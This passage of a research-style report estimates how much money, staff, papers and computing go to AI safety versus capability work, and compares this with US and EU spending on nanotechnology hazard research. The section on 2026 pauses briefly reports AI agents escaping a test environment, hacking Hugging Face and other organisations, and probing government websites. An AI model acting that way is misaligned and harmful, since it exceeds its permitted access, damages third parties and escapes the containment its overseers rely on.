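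Companies also give some money and computing to outside safety researchers. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a joint safety fund of just over $10 million, most of which they distributed in 2024 and 2025. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. By Nvidia's valuation, that averages $50 million a year, which would be more than McAleese's total estimate for the four companies' safety teams.

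McAleese's best guess for academic funding of AI safety was $1 million a year. He put the figure at $220,000 if he counted only researchers connected with effective altruism, a movement that funds causes where it expects to do the most good. With a wider definition, it could be as high as $64 million.

### Three measures of capability spending

Capital expenditure is the easiest to find because listed companies report it every quarter. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after first-quarter results and cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion, as Fortune reported in July 2026, and Alphabet has raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion,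 according to SiliconANGLE.

These totals greatly overstate research spending, and Amazon's includes warehouses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates worldwide AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year, but finds that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the companies building the most advanced models. Capital expenditure also buys assets that last several years, while a safety grant mostly pays for salaries and computing time.

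Spending on research computing is a much better measure for this comparison. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The other 90% paid for basic research, experiments and the generation of artificial training data. Epoch AI based these figures on press reports of OpenAI's total computing costs that year, when the company rented nearly all its computing, and on its own estimate of the cost of the final runs. Counting only final training runs would therefore miss most of the cost of capability research.

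Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* projected that OpenAI's spending on research computing would rise to about $9 billion in 2025. That is more than twice the $3.5 billion in AI safety funding, across all years, that Manifund's Trace database had recorded by November 2026. The database's dated grants go back to 2007, and Manifund says the total includes guesses for funders who don't report their giving.

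The third measure is the pay of research staff. It would be the natural comparison for McAleese's company estimate, which he built from wages, but companies seldom publish their research payrolls. Pay is still too large to leave out. If a company with OpenAI's 2025 computing costs employed 2,000 capability researchers at an average cost of $1 million each, including their pay would raise its research total from $9 billion to $11 billion.

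### Why published ratios differ so much

The ratios in the table set safety money against capability money, so 1:18 corresponds to a safety share of 5.3%.

| Safety money | Capability money | Ratio | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable funders, 2025: $508 million | OpenAI's research computing, 2025: $9 billion | 1:18 | Manifund, Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI |
| Charitable funders, 2024: $206 million | OpenAI's research computing, 2024: $5 billion | 1:24 | McAleese, Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI |
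| Charitable funders, expected in 2026: $1.85 billion | Four companies' capital expenditure, planned for 2026: $725 billion | 1:390 | Manifund, Tom's Hardware |
| Charitable funders, 2025: $508 million | Four companies' capital expenditure, 2025: $410 billion | 1:810 | Manifund, Coefficient Giving, Tom's Hardware |
| All funders McAleese counted, 2024: $111 million | Worldwide AI capital expenditure, annual rate in 2026: about $1 trillion | 1:9,000 | McAleese, Epoch AI |

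Getting a ratio close to 1:10,000 requires comparing an old, narrow safety figure with a recent capability figure that is as broad as possible. McAleese's total was the best available for a while, but safety funding has multiplied since 2024. A trillion dollars a year is a fair description of the AI building boom, but most of that money isn't spent on research.

The comparison also depends on who counts as the safety field. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), an investor's annual review, says that all 11 major US safety organisations would together spend $133 million in 2025, less than the leading AI companies spend in a day. This implies that those companies together spend more than $48 billion a year, or more than 365 times as much as the 11 organisations. The $133 million is about a quarter of what charitable funders gave that year, because it leaves out foreign groups, universities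 and smaller projects. Its ratio to the four companies' capital expenditure would be 1:3,100.

The fairest comparison is between research spending on both sides, so research computing is the best available measure of capability spending. OpenAI is only part of the industry. If the leading developers together spent five times as much on research computing as OpenAI did in 2025, the total would be $45 billion, and the ratio of the $508 million from charitable funders to that total would be about 1:90. The ratio would pass 1:100 if capability spending also included research pay, or if safety spending excluded courses and conferences.

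But that still leaves out safety research inside the companies, which could change the answer more than anything else. If 2% of the $45 billion went to safety, that would be $900 million, more than charitable funders gave in 2025, and the ratio would be about 1:30. If it were 0.2%, the ratio would be about 1:75. Outsiders can't tell which percentage is closer, so a range of 1:30 to 1:200 is a better answer for 2025 than any single figure.

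Whether the gap is closing also depends on which capability spending is used for comparison. Charitable funding for safety should grow about 3.6 times between 2025 and 2026, while the four companies' capital expenditure was due to grow about 1.8 times, so safety is gaining quickly by that measure. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, for research and customers together, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If research took the same share as in 2025, a little over half, it would cost about $27 billion, and the ratio of charitable safety funding to OpenAI's research computing would improve only from 1:18 to 1:15. If half of Coefficient's $1 billion paid for work in later years, the ratio would be about 1:20, slightly worse than in 2025.

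## What share of AI papers, researchers and company effort goes to safety?

About 8% of the papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026 were about safety, up from 0.3% at three such conferences in 2019. Safety's share of all English-language AI research was between 2% and 3% in the years up to 2024. Companies reveal much less about their work. About 3% of the people at four leading AI developers work on safety, according to an outside estimate. OpenAI promised its best-known safety team 20% of its computing power but, according to a news report, gave it 1% to 2%.

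### Papers

The commonly quoted figure of 2% for safety's share of AI articles comes from ETO, which defines safety research broadly. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and its *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million AI articles in the same period. Those totals put the share at 2.5%, so 2% is a rough figure. Yearly output of safety articles more than quadrupled over the period, but output of AI articles more than doubled, so safety's share roughly doubled at most. For 2018–2023, ETO found about 45,000 safety articles and still put the share at about 2%.

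ETO has since extended its data to 2024 without giving an overall safety share, but its other figures allow an estimate of nearly 3%. It lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors for 2019–2024 and says they make up 21% of all safety articles, so the total is about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine are roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles.

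The share differs widely between countries. Semafor, using earlier ETO data, reported that safety made up 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021, compared with 1% of Chinese ones. But China's yearly output of safety articles more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2024, and India's grew about 16-fold, while American output grew by two-thirds.

A 2026 classification of conference papers shows a much steeper rise than ETO's figures. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it to one of four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capability.

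| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

NeurIPS takes place late in the year, so the 2026 figure covers only the other two conferences. All three have had similar shares of safety papers, so adding NeurIPS probably won't change the figure much.

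ETO's nearly 3% and the conferences' 8.3% cover different years. From 2019 to 2024, the period ETO covers, the three conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%. ETO's share is higher, probably because it counts bias and explainability as safety research, while the conference classification puts them in other classes. ETO's total also includes every kind of AI article, including applied work in fields such as medicine, which probably lowers its share. Its six-year totals don't show the jump after 2023, and its data end before the two years with the highest conference shares.

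Other counts support the rise. Silva's study of ten conferences put safety at 3.1% of papers from 2020 to 2025, and the three-conference data give 3.2% for those years. Both used language models to classify papers, so they could share some errors. A keyword search of preprints (papers posted online before peer review) found 351 on AI safety in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025.

The growth is uneven across topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 657 are about interpretability and 457 are about alignment training, which teaches models to behave as people want. Only nine are about controlling untrustworthy models, and three are about biological risk. Some safety researchers publish mainly in reports, blog posts and workshops, so the conference data understate their work. But the data also include many alignment training papers that researchers might have written anyway, because the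 same methods make chatbots more useful to customers.

Most of the new papers come from people outside the dedicated safety field. The compilers searched the papers' author affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could get. They think they missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would add fewer than 20 linked papers. Between those two years, papers without a link rose from 4 to 804, which was about 85% of the growth.

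Safety research has therefore spread well beyond the groups that charitable funders set up to do it. The funding may still have been necessary, because a paper's acknowledgements wouldn't show that a researcher had taken a funded safety course before joining an ordinary university laboratory. Among charitable funders, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is credited in by far the most papers, with 120 against 10 for the next one.

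### People

McAleese, who also estimated safety funding, put the number of people working on AI safety in 2022 at about 400 full-time equivalents, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. His 2025 figure was about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. He used web searches and an AI research tool to list every safety organisation he could find, then estimated from their websites how many people worked on safety at each.

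Technical staff doubled in three years while non-technical staff grew fivefold, so research grew more slowly than the total suggests. Many of the 500 non-technical staff don't do research. They include an estimated 50 people at the European Union's AI Office, which is a regulator, and 20 at Pause AI, a campaign group. McAleese may also have overcounted at broad institutes. He counted 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a staff member thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant to the risks of highly advanced AI.

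McAleese probably undercounted safety researchers more than he overcounted them. He counted people at organisations that focus on safety or contribute a lot to it, so he missed many academics who study the same problems under another name, along with several Chinese institutes. His figures for the groups he included can also be too low. He listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there put the technical staff at about 18.

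If more than 80% of the safety papers in the 2026 conference data came from authors with no visible link to a safety organisation or funder, a list of safety organisations will miss most of the people who wrote them. Many of those people presumably spend only part of their time on safety. McAleese's 600 is a reasonable estimate of the number of specialists, but the number of full-time equivalents in the whole field could be several times larger.

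### Staff at the leading companies

McAleese's 2025 list has 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These are outside estimates because the companies don't publish the numbers. The companies also declined to give figures to Olson for her March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for staff who do safety work.

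Glass.ai found 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column reprinted in Mint. The four companies employ more than 11,000 people, so at most 3.4% of their staff work on safety.

This is a share of all 11,000 staff, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, who do neither safety nor capability research. If 4,000 of the staff were researchers, including all 373 safety staff, safety's share of research staff would be 9%. But Glass.ai defined safety work broadly. It included people who keep systems secure, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug-bounty schemes, which pay people to report flaws. So some of the 373 are not safety researchers, and a few may not be employees.

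OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimate was too low, but none offered another. Anthropic said that Glass.ai's count of 119 people there "materially understates" the number whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its main teams. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it, and a company exaggerating its safety work could say the same. Glass.ai's count is also three times McAleese's figure for Anthropic six months earlier. Hiring may explain some of the gap, but Glass.ai's wider definition probably explains more.

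Even an exact headcount would be a poor guide to what staff achieve. Olson notes that about a dozen of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of its work on protein folding, and she uses this to show that companies get a lot of praise for small projects that benefit the public. But the work also won its leaders a Nobel Prize, so a small team can make a large contribution if its problem is solvable and the company gives it what it needs.

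### What companies publish

Published research is easier to count than staff. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used the titles of posts and papers to estimate how the safety share of research changed at three companies. The share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety. The fall surprised Finke, who suggested it might only reflect more posts from Anthropic's product teams. A reader offered another possible explanation, which was that Finke's program hadn't searched the separate alignment blog where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts.

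One reader raised a more basic objection, that AI companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so their publications can overstate safety's share. The reader also noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work on biology and other sciences, which lowers its safety share without showing how it divides its effort on chatbots. Finke answered that he expected successful capability results to be published after about six months, but the reader replied that the leading companies seldom publish them at all.

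*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Between January 2020 and March 2025, safety and reliability appear to have made up 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. These shares assume that the study's table counts safety and reliability papers separately from other generative AI papers, because the study's overall total of 9,439 adds up only that way. On that assumption, the companies wrote 383 papers on safety and reliability and 2,157 other generative AI papers.

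The companies' safety papers were mostly about training and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for dangers that appear once people use a product, such as misinformation, manipulative persuasion, invented facts, copyright violations, and bad medical or financial advice. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with these high-stakes problems, compared with 6% of the academic ones. The 4% figure covers only this neglected area, so it is not the companies' overall safety share.

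Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for part of the gap. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its product could lose customers or help someone sue it. Universities don't face that risk, but they lack the records of conversations and failures they need to study the harm. The researchers acknowledge that companies revise their models in response to user reports, so companies may know more about these dangers than they publish. But other companies and the public can't learn from what isn't published.

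Paper counts can also mislead about who does safety research. Microsoft, IBM and Baidu are among the ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's latest data, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in the public database they used, so they collected them from the site.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

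In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Because OpenAI's computing power was growing quickly, the promised amount would have been much less than 20% of what the company used in later years. The promise was still unusually specific because it included a number for outsiders to check.

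OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year, after both leaders resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that its total allocation of computing power never came close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team had received around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. These accounts come from insiders rather than company records.

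Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Of that, 20% would be $1 billion, almost five times what charitable funders gave to AI safety that year, while 1% to 2% would be $50 million to $100 million. The team's share excludes safety work by other OpenAI teams, such as testing models and working to make them refuse harmful requests.

Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) had left by August 2024. They may have continued the same research elsewhere, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic. A move like his lowers one company's safety share without reducing the number of people in the field.

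### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do about safety instead of counting their staff. Independent experts assess nine companies twice a year, and the institute publishes the grades to put reputational pressure on them. The July edition used 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

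Finke called the index a much better version of his own count. It covers practices that a list of publications misses, but it doesn't measure what share of a company's effort goes to safety. Sharing information is one of the six areas it grades, so a company could raise its grade by publishing more about its tests without hiring any researchers. Risk assessment is more closely linked to research. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first in that area because it runs a broader set of tests and works with a range of outside testers.

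The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on 7 July. Two of the four nonetheless paused some of their work within weeks.

### Pauses and staff moves in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported three incidents in which agents reached the internet and hacked other organisations, according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The same month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving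 our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

A pause in capability research can prevent harm and give researchers time, but it isn't safety research, and it raises the safety share only slightly unless the company also moves resources. Suppose a company uses 2% of its computing power for safety research and the rest for capability research. If it stops all capability research for two weeks and leaves the chips idle, safety's share for the year rises from 2% to 2.1%. If it gives those chips to its safety researchers instead, the share rises to 5.8%, though the announcement of a pause would look the same in both cases.

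Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most of that work probably doesn't count as research either. Closing a known security hole or limiting what an agent can reach on a network makes the system safer by using existing knowledge. Safety research would include developing a new way to keep an agent inside a test environment and measuring how well it works. ETO also leaves most privacy work out of its definition of AI safety.

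Adding the 150 people to the 119 that Glass.ai found at Anthropic would more than double the count of the company's safety staff, to 269, even if none of the 150 did any research. They came from product teams, so the move may not have taken anyone away from capability research.

Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president in July, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Outsiders can therefore no longer use the size of a separate safety department as a rough guide to how many OpenAI staff work on safety. The merger could give safety researchers more influence over how OpenAI builds its models, or it could make their work a lower priority than capability goals.

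Job titles have also become a less reliable way to count safety staff. After the Hugging Face incident, Marketing Brew found that OpenAI was advertising jobs explaining its safety work to the public. One was for a "strategic narrative and impact lead", who would shape how the company communicates its technical safety work. A search of LinkedIn profiles for the word "safety" could easily include whoever took that job.

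A headcount also doesn't show who leaves. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest at how carelessly he thought companies were building AI. thezvi writes in the blog post *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers the same week. Four people are about 1% of the staff Glass.ai found at the four companies, but Robinson knew the evidence on all of OpenAI's major releases.

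### Does money follow attention?

A 2026 dataset covers 323 events in AI safety from 2005 to June 2026. Its compiler sorted $764 million of grants by topic and compared them with the number of preprints on each topic every year. Funders are probably responding to researchers if papers on a topic multiply before grants arrive, but they may be creating the field if the grants come first.

Preprints on interpretability rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, though the dataset has only about $1 million in grants for the topic. That is about 37 times as many preprints as the grants would produce at the average rate for all topics. Total spending on interpretability must be far more than $1 million. If the 40 safety researchers whom McAleese listed at Anthropic, mostly for interpretability, earned $200,000 each, their wages alone would come to $8 million a year. The dataset also has $84 million in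 grants that it doesn't assign to a safety topic, and it counts investment separately, including $50 million in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

Funding came before papers in research on controlling untrustworthy models. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research about $25 million between 2021 and 2023, and the FTX Future Fund added $6.6 million in 2022. Redwood set out a formal research programme on control in 2023, and by 2026 the three big conferences had accepted only nine papers on control. This count isn't a fair measure of what the grants achieved, because some of the money paid for other projects and Redwood publishes much of its work elsewhere. Funding also grew ahead of papers in AI governance, where yearly grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023.

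By contrast, specialist groups were already testing for dangerous capabilities by 2022, but the dataset records no grants for this work before 2024. It then records about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Most of this came from new government institutes in Canada, Australia and the European Union. The compiler counted their stated programme budgets as money for testing, although the institutes also do other work, so the jump is partly a result of this classification.

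Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of research spreading without grants. Preprints on it and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and the dataset has no grants for the topic. Companies found that it made chatbots easier to sell, so they paid for it themselves. Control research has had much less commercial use so far, which may be why charities had to pay for it first.

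These comparisons can't prove that money caused research or the reverse. A keyword search finds a topic only once researchers agree on a name for it, so preprints can seem to lag behind grants even when the work started before the grants did. The comparisons also leave out company budgets, which may be the largest source of money for topics such as interpretability.

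## Did research on the hazards of nanotechnology keep pace?

In the United States, research on the hazards of nanotechnology kept pace for a while. Hazard research, the usual name for safety research in this field, grew from 3.4% of federal nanotechnology research spending in 2007 to 7.4% in 2013, then fell to about 2.4% by 2024. In the President's budget request to Congress for 2026, the share was 1.1%. The US government has published its own figure for spending on nanotechnology hazard research for most of the past 20 years, whereas estimates of AI safety spending come mostly from outsiders.

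Nanotechnology means controlling matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres. (A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick.) At this scale a familiar material can become stronger, conduct electricity better or react more readily with other chemicals. These changes make the materials useful, but they also mean that a substance that is harmless in a lump may be harmful as particles small enough to breathe in.

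### Federal spending since 2007

The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton launched in 2000, coordinates the work of about 20 federal agencies. It has no central fund. Each agency reports its own nanotechnology spending by category, and the initiative adds up the figures. Hazard research shared a category with education and social questions until 2007.

The figures up to 2012 come from Sargent (2013), *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a report for Congress. Those for 2013 to 2015 come from the Congressional Research Service's later edition of the same report. The rest come from two annual budget reports by the National Science and Technology Council, the *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2021 Budget* (2020) and the *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

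| Fiscal year | Hazard research, $ million | All nanotechnology research, $ million | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 48.3 | 1,424.1 | 3.4% | Sargent |
| 2008 | 67.9 | 1,554.4 | 4.4% | Sargent |
| 2009 (without stimulus money) | 74.5 | 1,701.5 | 4.4% | Sargent |
| 2010 | 90.2 | 1,912.8 | 4.7% | Sargent |
| 2011 | 88.0 | 1,847.3 | 4.8% | Sargent |
| 2012 | 109.9 | 1,857.3 | 5.9% | Sargent |
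| 2013 | 115.1 | 1,550.2 | 7.4% | Congressional Research Service |
| 2014 | 102.1 | 1,574.3 | 6.5% | Congressional Research Service |
| 2015 (estimate) | 98.9 | 1,487.8 | 6.6% | Congressional Research Service |
| 2019 | 76.7 | 1,858.3 | 4.1% | National Science and Technology Council, 2020 |
| 2020 (estimate) | 68.2 | 1,839.7 | 3.7% | National Science and Technology Council, 2020 |
| 2024 (wider category) | 53.9 | 2,248.3 | 2.4% | National Science and Technology Council, 2026 |
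| 2025 (estimate, wider category) | 49.1 | 2,122.4 | 2.3% | National Science and Technology Council, 2026 |
| 2026 (request, wider category) | 15.5 | 1,449.1 | 1.1% | National Science and Technology Council, 2026 |

The figures for 2024 to 2026 cover "responsible development", which includes research on hazards and on ethical, legal and social questions. In 2015 agencies counted the ethical, legal and social research as foundational science. Hazard research as defined in 2015 would therefore make up less than 2.4% of the 2024 total, unless agencies have since moved some of it into other categories.

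The 2026 figure is only a request. Congress decides what agencies can spend, and agencies often report more spending on nanotechnology research than planned. For 2019 the President requested $1.40 billion, but the agencies eventually reported $1.86 billion. The National Science and Technology Council explains that much of the money now comes from general research programmes, so agencies can't predict how many nanotechnology proposals will win grants.

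Hazard research's share of total nanotechnology spending peaked in 2013 partly because the total fell. Spending on hazard research grew by only $5.2 million that year, while the Defense Department's reported nanotechnology spending fell from $426 million to $170 million. If the Defense Department had kept spending $426 million a year, the share would still have peaked in 2013, at 6.4%, before dropping to 5.6% in 2014.

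The agencies' total for 2020 omits $2.9 billion of supplemental spending by the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which develops drugs and vaccines for emergencies. Including that money would cut the share for hazards research that year from 3.7% to 1.4%.

### Outside pressure and a dispute over counting

Congress made hazard spending easier to see. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 required the initiative to divide its spending into categories, so that legislators could compare them and shift money between them. It also required regular outside reviews, including one at least every two years that had to consider the balance of funding. In 2007 a new strategic plan gave hazard research its own category, which showed that it received less than a twenty-eighth of the money.

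According to the Congressional Research Service, some campaign groups argued that the government was promoting nanotechnology without doing enough to study its dangers, and at least one wanted a moratorium on research and new products containing synthetic nanoparticles.

The US government put its 2005 spending on hazard research at $38.5 million, or 3.2% of its $1.2 billion nanotechnology budget. Andrew Maynard, a physicist at the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in Washington, reviewed the projects and reported in 2006 that only about $11 million, or 0.9%, went to work highly relevant to risk. He called for at least $100 million over the next two years.

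The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reached a milder conclusion in 2008. It examined 119 projects, costing $37.7 million in total, that agencies had classed as hazard research in 2006. It found that 22 of them, which received about a fifth of the money, were mainly about something else. Many of the 22 aimed to use nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect other hazards, not to find out whether nanomaterials are dangerous.

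The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, also criticised the agencies in 2008. It found that their research strategy for nanotechnology hazards lacked clear goals and a plan for reaching them.

From 2007 to 2013, official spending on hazard research grew by a factor of about 2.4, while the total nanotechnology budget grew by only 9%. The timing suggests that the criticism worked but doesn't prove it, because sales of products containing nanomaterials were also growing, which gave regulators their own reasons to want more research.

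Agencies later argued that the official figure was too low. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2017 Budget* put hazard research at nearly 7% of the budget request, or about 10% with related work in the initiative's "signature" projects included. One of these projects developed sensors, including some to detect nanomaterials in the environment. The President's science adviser used the 10% figure in his covering letter to Congress.

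The wider count probably also explains the National Science and Technology Council's claim that hazard spending from 2006 to 2015 exceeded $1 billion. The published hazard figures for 2007 to 2015, including $12 million of stimulus money, add up to about $807 million. Adding all 2006 spending on hazards, education and social questions would bring the total to only $880 million.

The gap between Maynard's strict count and the agencies' generous one is larger than any change in hazard research's share over time. The two counts cover different years, so comparing them can't show a trend, but it does show how much the share depends on judgements about what counts as hazard research. For example, a sensor that detects silver particles in river water could be classed as a safety tool, a commercial product or both.

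These figures all exclude research by companies. Sargent cites an estimate by the consulting firm Lux Research that companies spent $9.6 billion on nanotechnology research worldwide in 2010, more than governments did. The share of that spent on studying hazards is unknown.

### Why the share fell

Between 2013 and 2024, the total nanotechnology budget grew by 45%, while spending on hazard research fell by 53% before adjusting for inflation. Hazard research's share of the budget fell from 7.4% to 2.4%. If agencies had kept hazard spending at $115.1 million, the share in 2024 would have been 5.1%, so the fall in hazard spending explains more of the drop than growth in the rest of the budget does.

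Some of the decline came from programmes ending. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) closed its centres for research on the health effects of nanotechnology, though it planned new grants on the same subject. The Environmental Protection Agency's nanotechnology budget, all of which now counts as hazard research or responsible development, fell from $14.6 million in 2013 to $4.3 million in 2024.

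Relabelling also explains part of the $22.8 million drop in hazard research funding between 2019 and 2024. The Food and Drug Administration accounts for $13.7 million of that drop. In 2019 it classed all $15.4 million of its nanotechnology research as hazard research. In 2024 it put only $1.7 million under responsible development and the other $10.7 million under foundational research and applications. The National Science and Technology Council says this other work also supports responsible development. Counting all of it as hazard research would raise the 2024 share from 2.4% to 2.9%, still well below the 2019 share of 4.1%.

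The 2026 budget request would cut total nanotechnology funding by 32% from the 2025 estimate, and funding for responsible development by 68%, more than any other category. Relabelling can't explain these cuts. Responsible development funding at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies dangers to workers, would fall from $8 million to zero. NIH would keep $8.2 million of its $19.1 million, and the National Science Foundation $3.2 million of its $13.5 million.

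### Hazard research in European programmes

The European Union funds much of its research through multi-year Framework Programmes. *Adequate and anticipatory research on the potential hazards of emerging technologies* (Hansen and Gee, 2014) compared what these programmes spent on developing technologies with what they spent on environmental, health and safety research. It relied on the European Commission's own classification of projects.

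| Field | Hazard research, € million | All research, € million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields, from 1994 | 625 | 96,175 | 0.6% |
| Information and communication technology | 17.7 | 18,779 | 0.09% |
| Nanotechnology | 112 | 4,900 | 2.3% |
| Biotechnology | 273 | 7,449 | 4% |

The overall figure of 0.6% is too low because it understates the share spent on hazards in the seventh programme, which ran from 2007 to 2013. Hansen and Gee had hazard spending for only the first three calls for proposals, which came to €265 million, but they divided it by the programme's full budget of €50.5 billion and got 0.5%. If those calls had distributed three-sevenths of the budget, the share would have been 1.2%.

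Hansen and Gee also included the fourth programme's €13.2 billion in the total, although they had no figure for its hazard research. In the fifth and sixth programmes, which have figures for both, the share was 1.1%. The true share was therefore probably about twice what they reported, and it doesn't seem to have fallen in the seventh programme.

The figures for individual fields have similar problems. The 2.3% for nanotechnology is probably an underestimate, because the nanotechnology total also covers new materials and production methods, and the €82 million of hazard research from the seventh programme covers only the years to 2011. For information technology, the study counted only research on electromagnetic fields, such as radiation from mobile phones, so the 0.09% excludes spending on computer security and privacy.

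For biotechnology, Hansen and Gee may instead have overstated spending on hazard research. Most of the money they counted, about €200 million, comes from a Commission report on research from 2001 to 2010, a longer period than the sixth programme, to which they assigned it.

National governments may have spent a larger share on hazards than the EU did. Between 2004 and 2009, Britain's main funder of engineering research spent about £220 million on uses of nanotechnology, while other public bodies spent less than £20 million on its hazards, or at most 8% of the total. Hansen and Gee also report that the Netherlands spent 15% of its public nanotechnology money on hazards and 85% on development, though their only source is a personal communication.

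### Causes, remedies and a proposed share

Hansen and Gee doubt that anyone chose these low shares. Many funders make separate decisions, so nobody is responsible for the overall balance. Funders may also be too optimistic about new technologies, avoid looking for risks that would be inconvenient to find, or leave the work to developers, who have little financial reason to do it.

Confident claims of safety can make research look unnecessary. In 1925 the General Motors inventor of leaded petrol told the US Surgeon General that the average street would have too little lead to detect, while admitting that nobody had taken any measurements. Hansen and Gee found the same mistake in claims that nanoparticles have no long-term effects. Almost nobody had done long-term studies, so the lack of evidence of harm did not show that nanoparticles were safe.

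Even funding for hazard research can go to the wrong hazards. Hansen and Gee cite environmental health researcher Philippe Grandjean's analysis of 78 journals, which published about 15,000 articles on lead, mercury and DDT between 2000 and 2009. Over the same period, only 352 articles mentioned any of eight newer chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency considered priorities, and none mentioned five others on the agency's list.

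Grandjean calls this "scientific inertia." Laboratories already have equipment for measuring the old chemicals, senior academics know them best, and a reviewer can be more confident that a study of lead will produce results on time. Scientists also want to repeat a finding many times before they accept it. Spending a larger share of research funding on safety would therefore not guarantee more research on new hazards.

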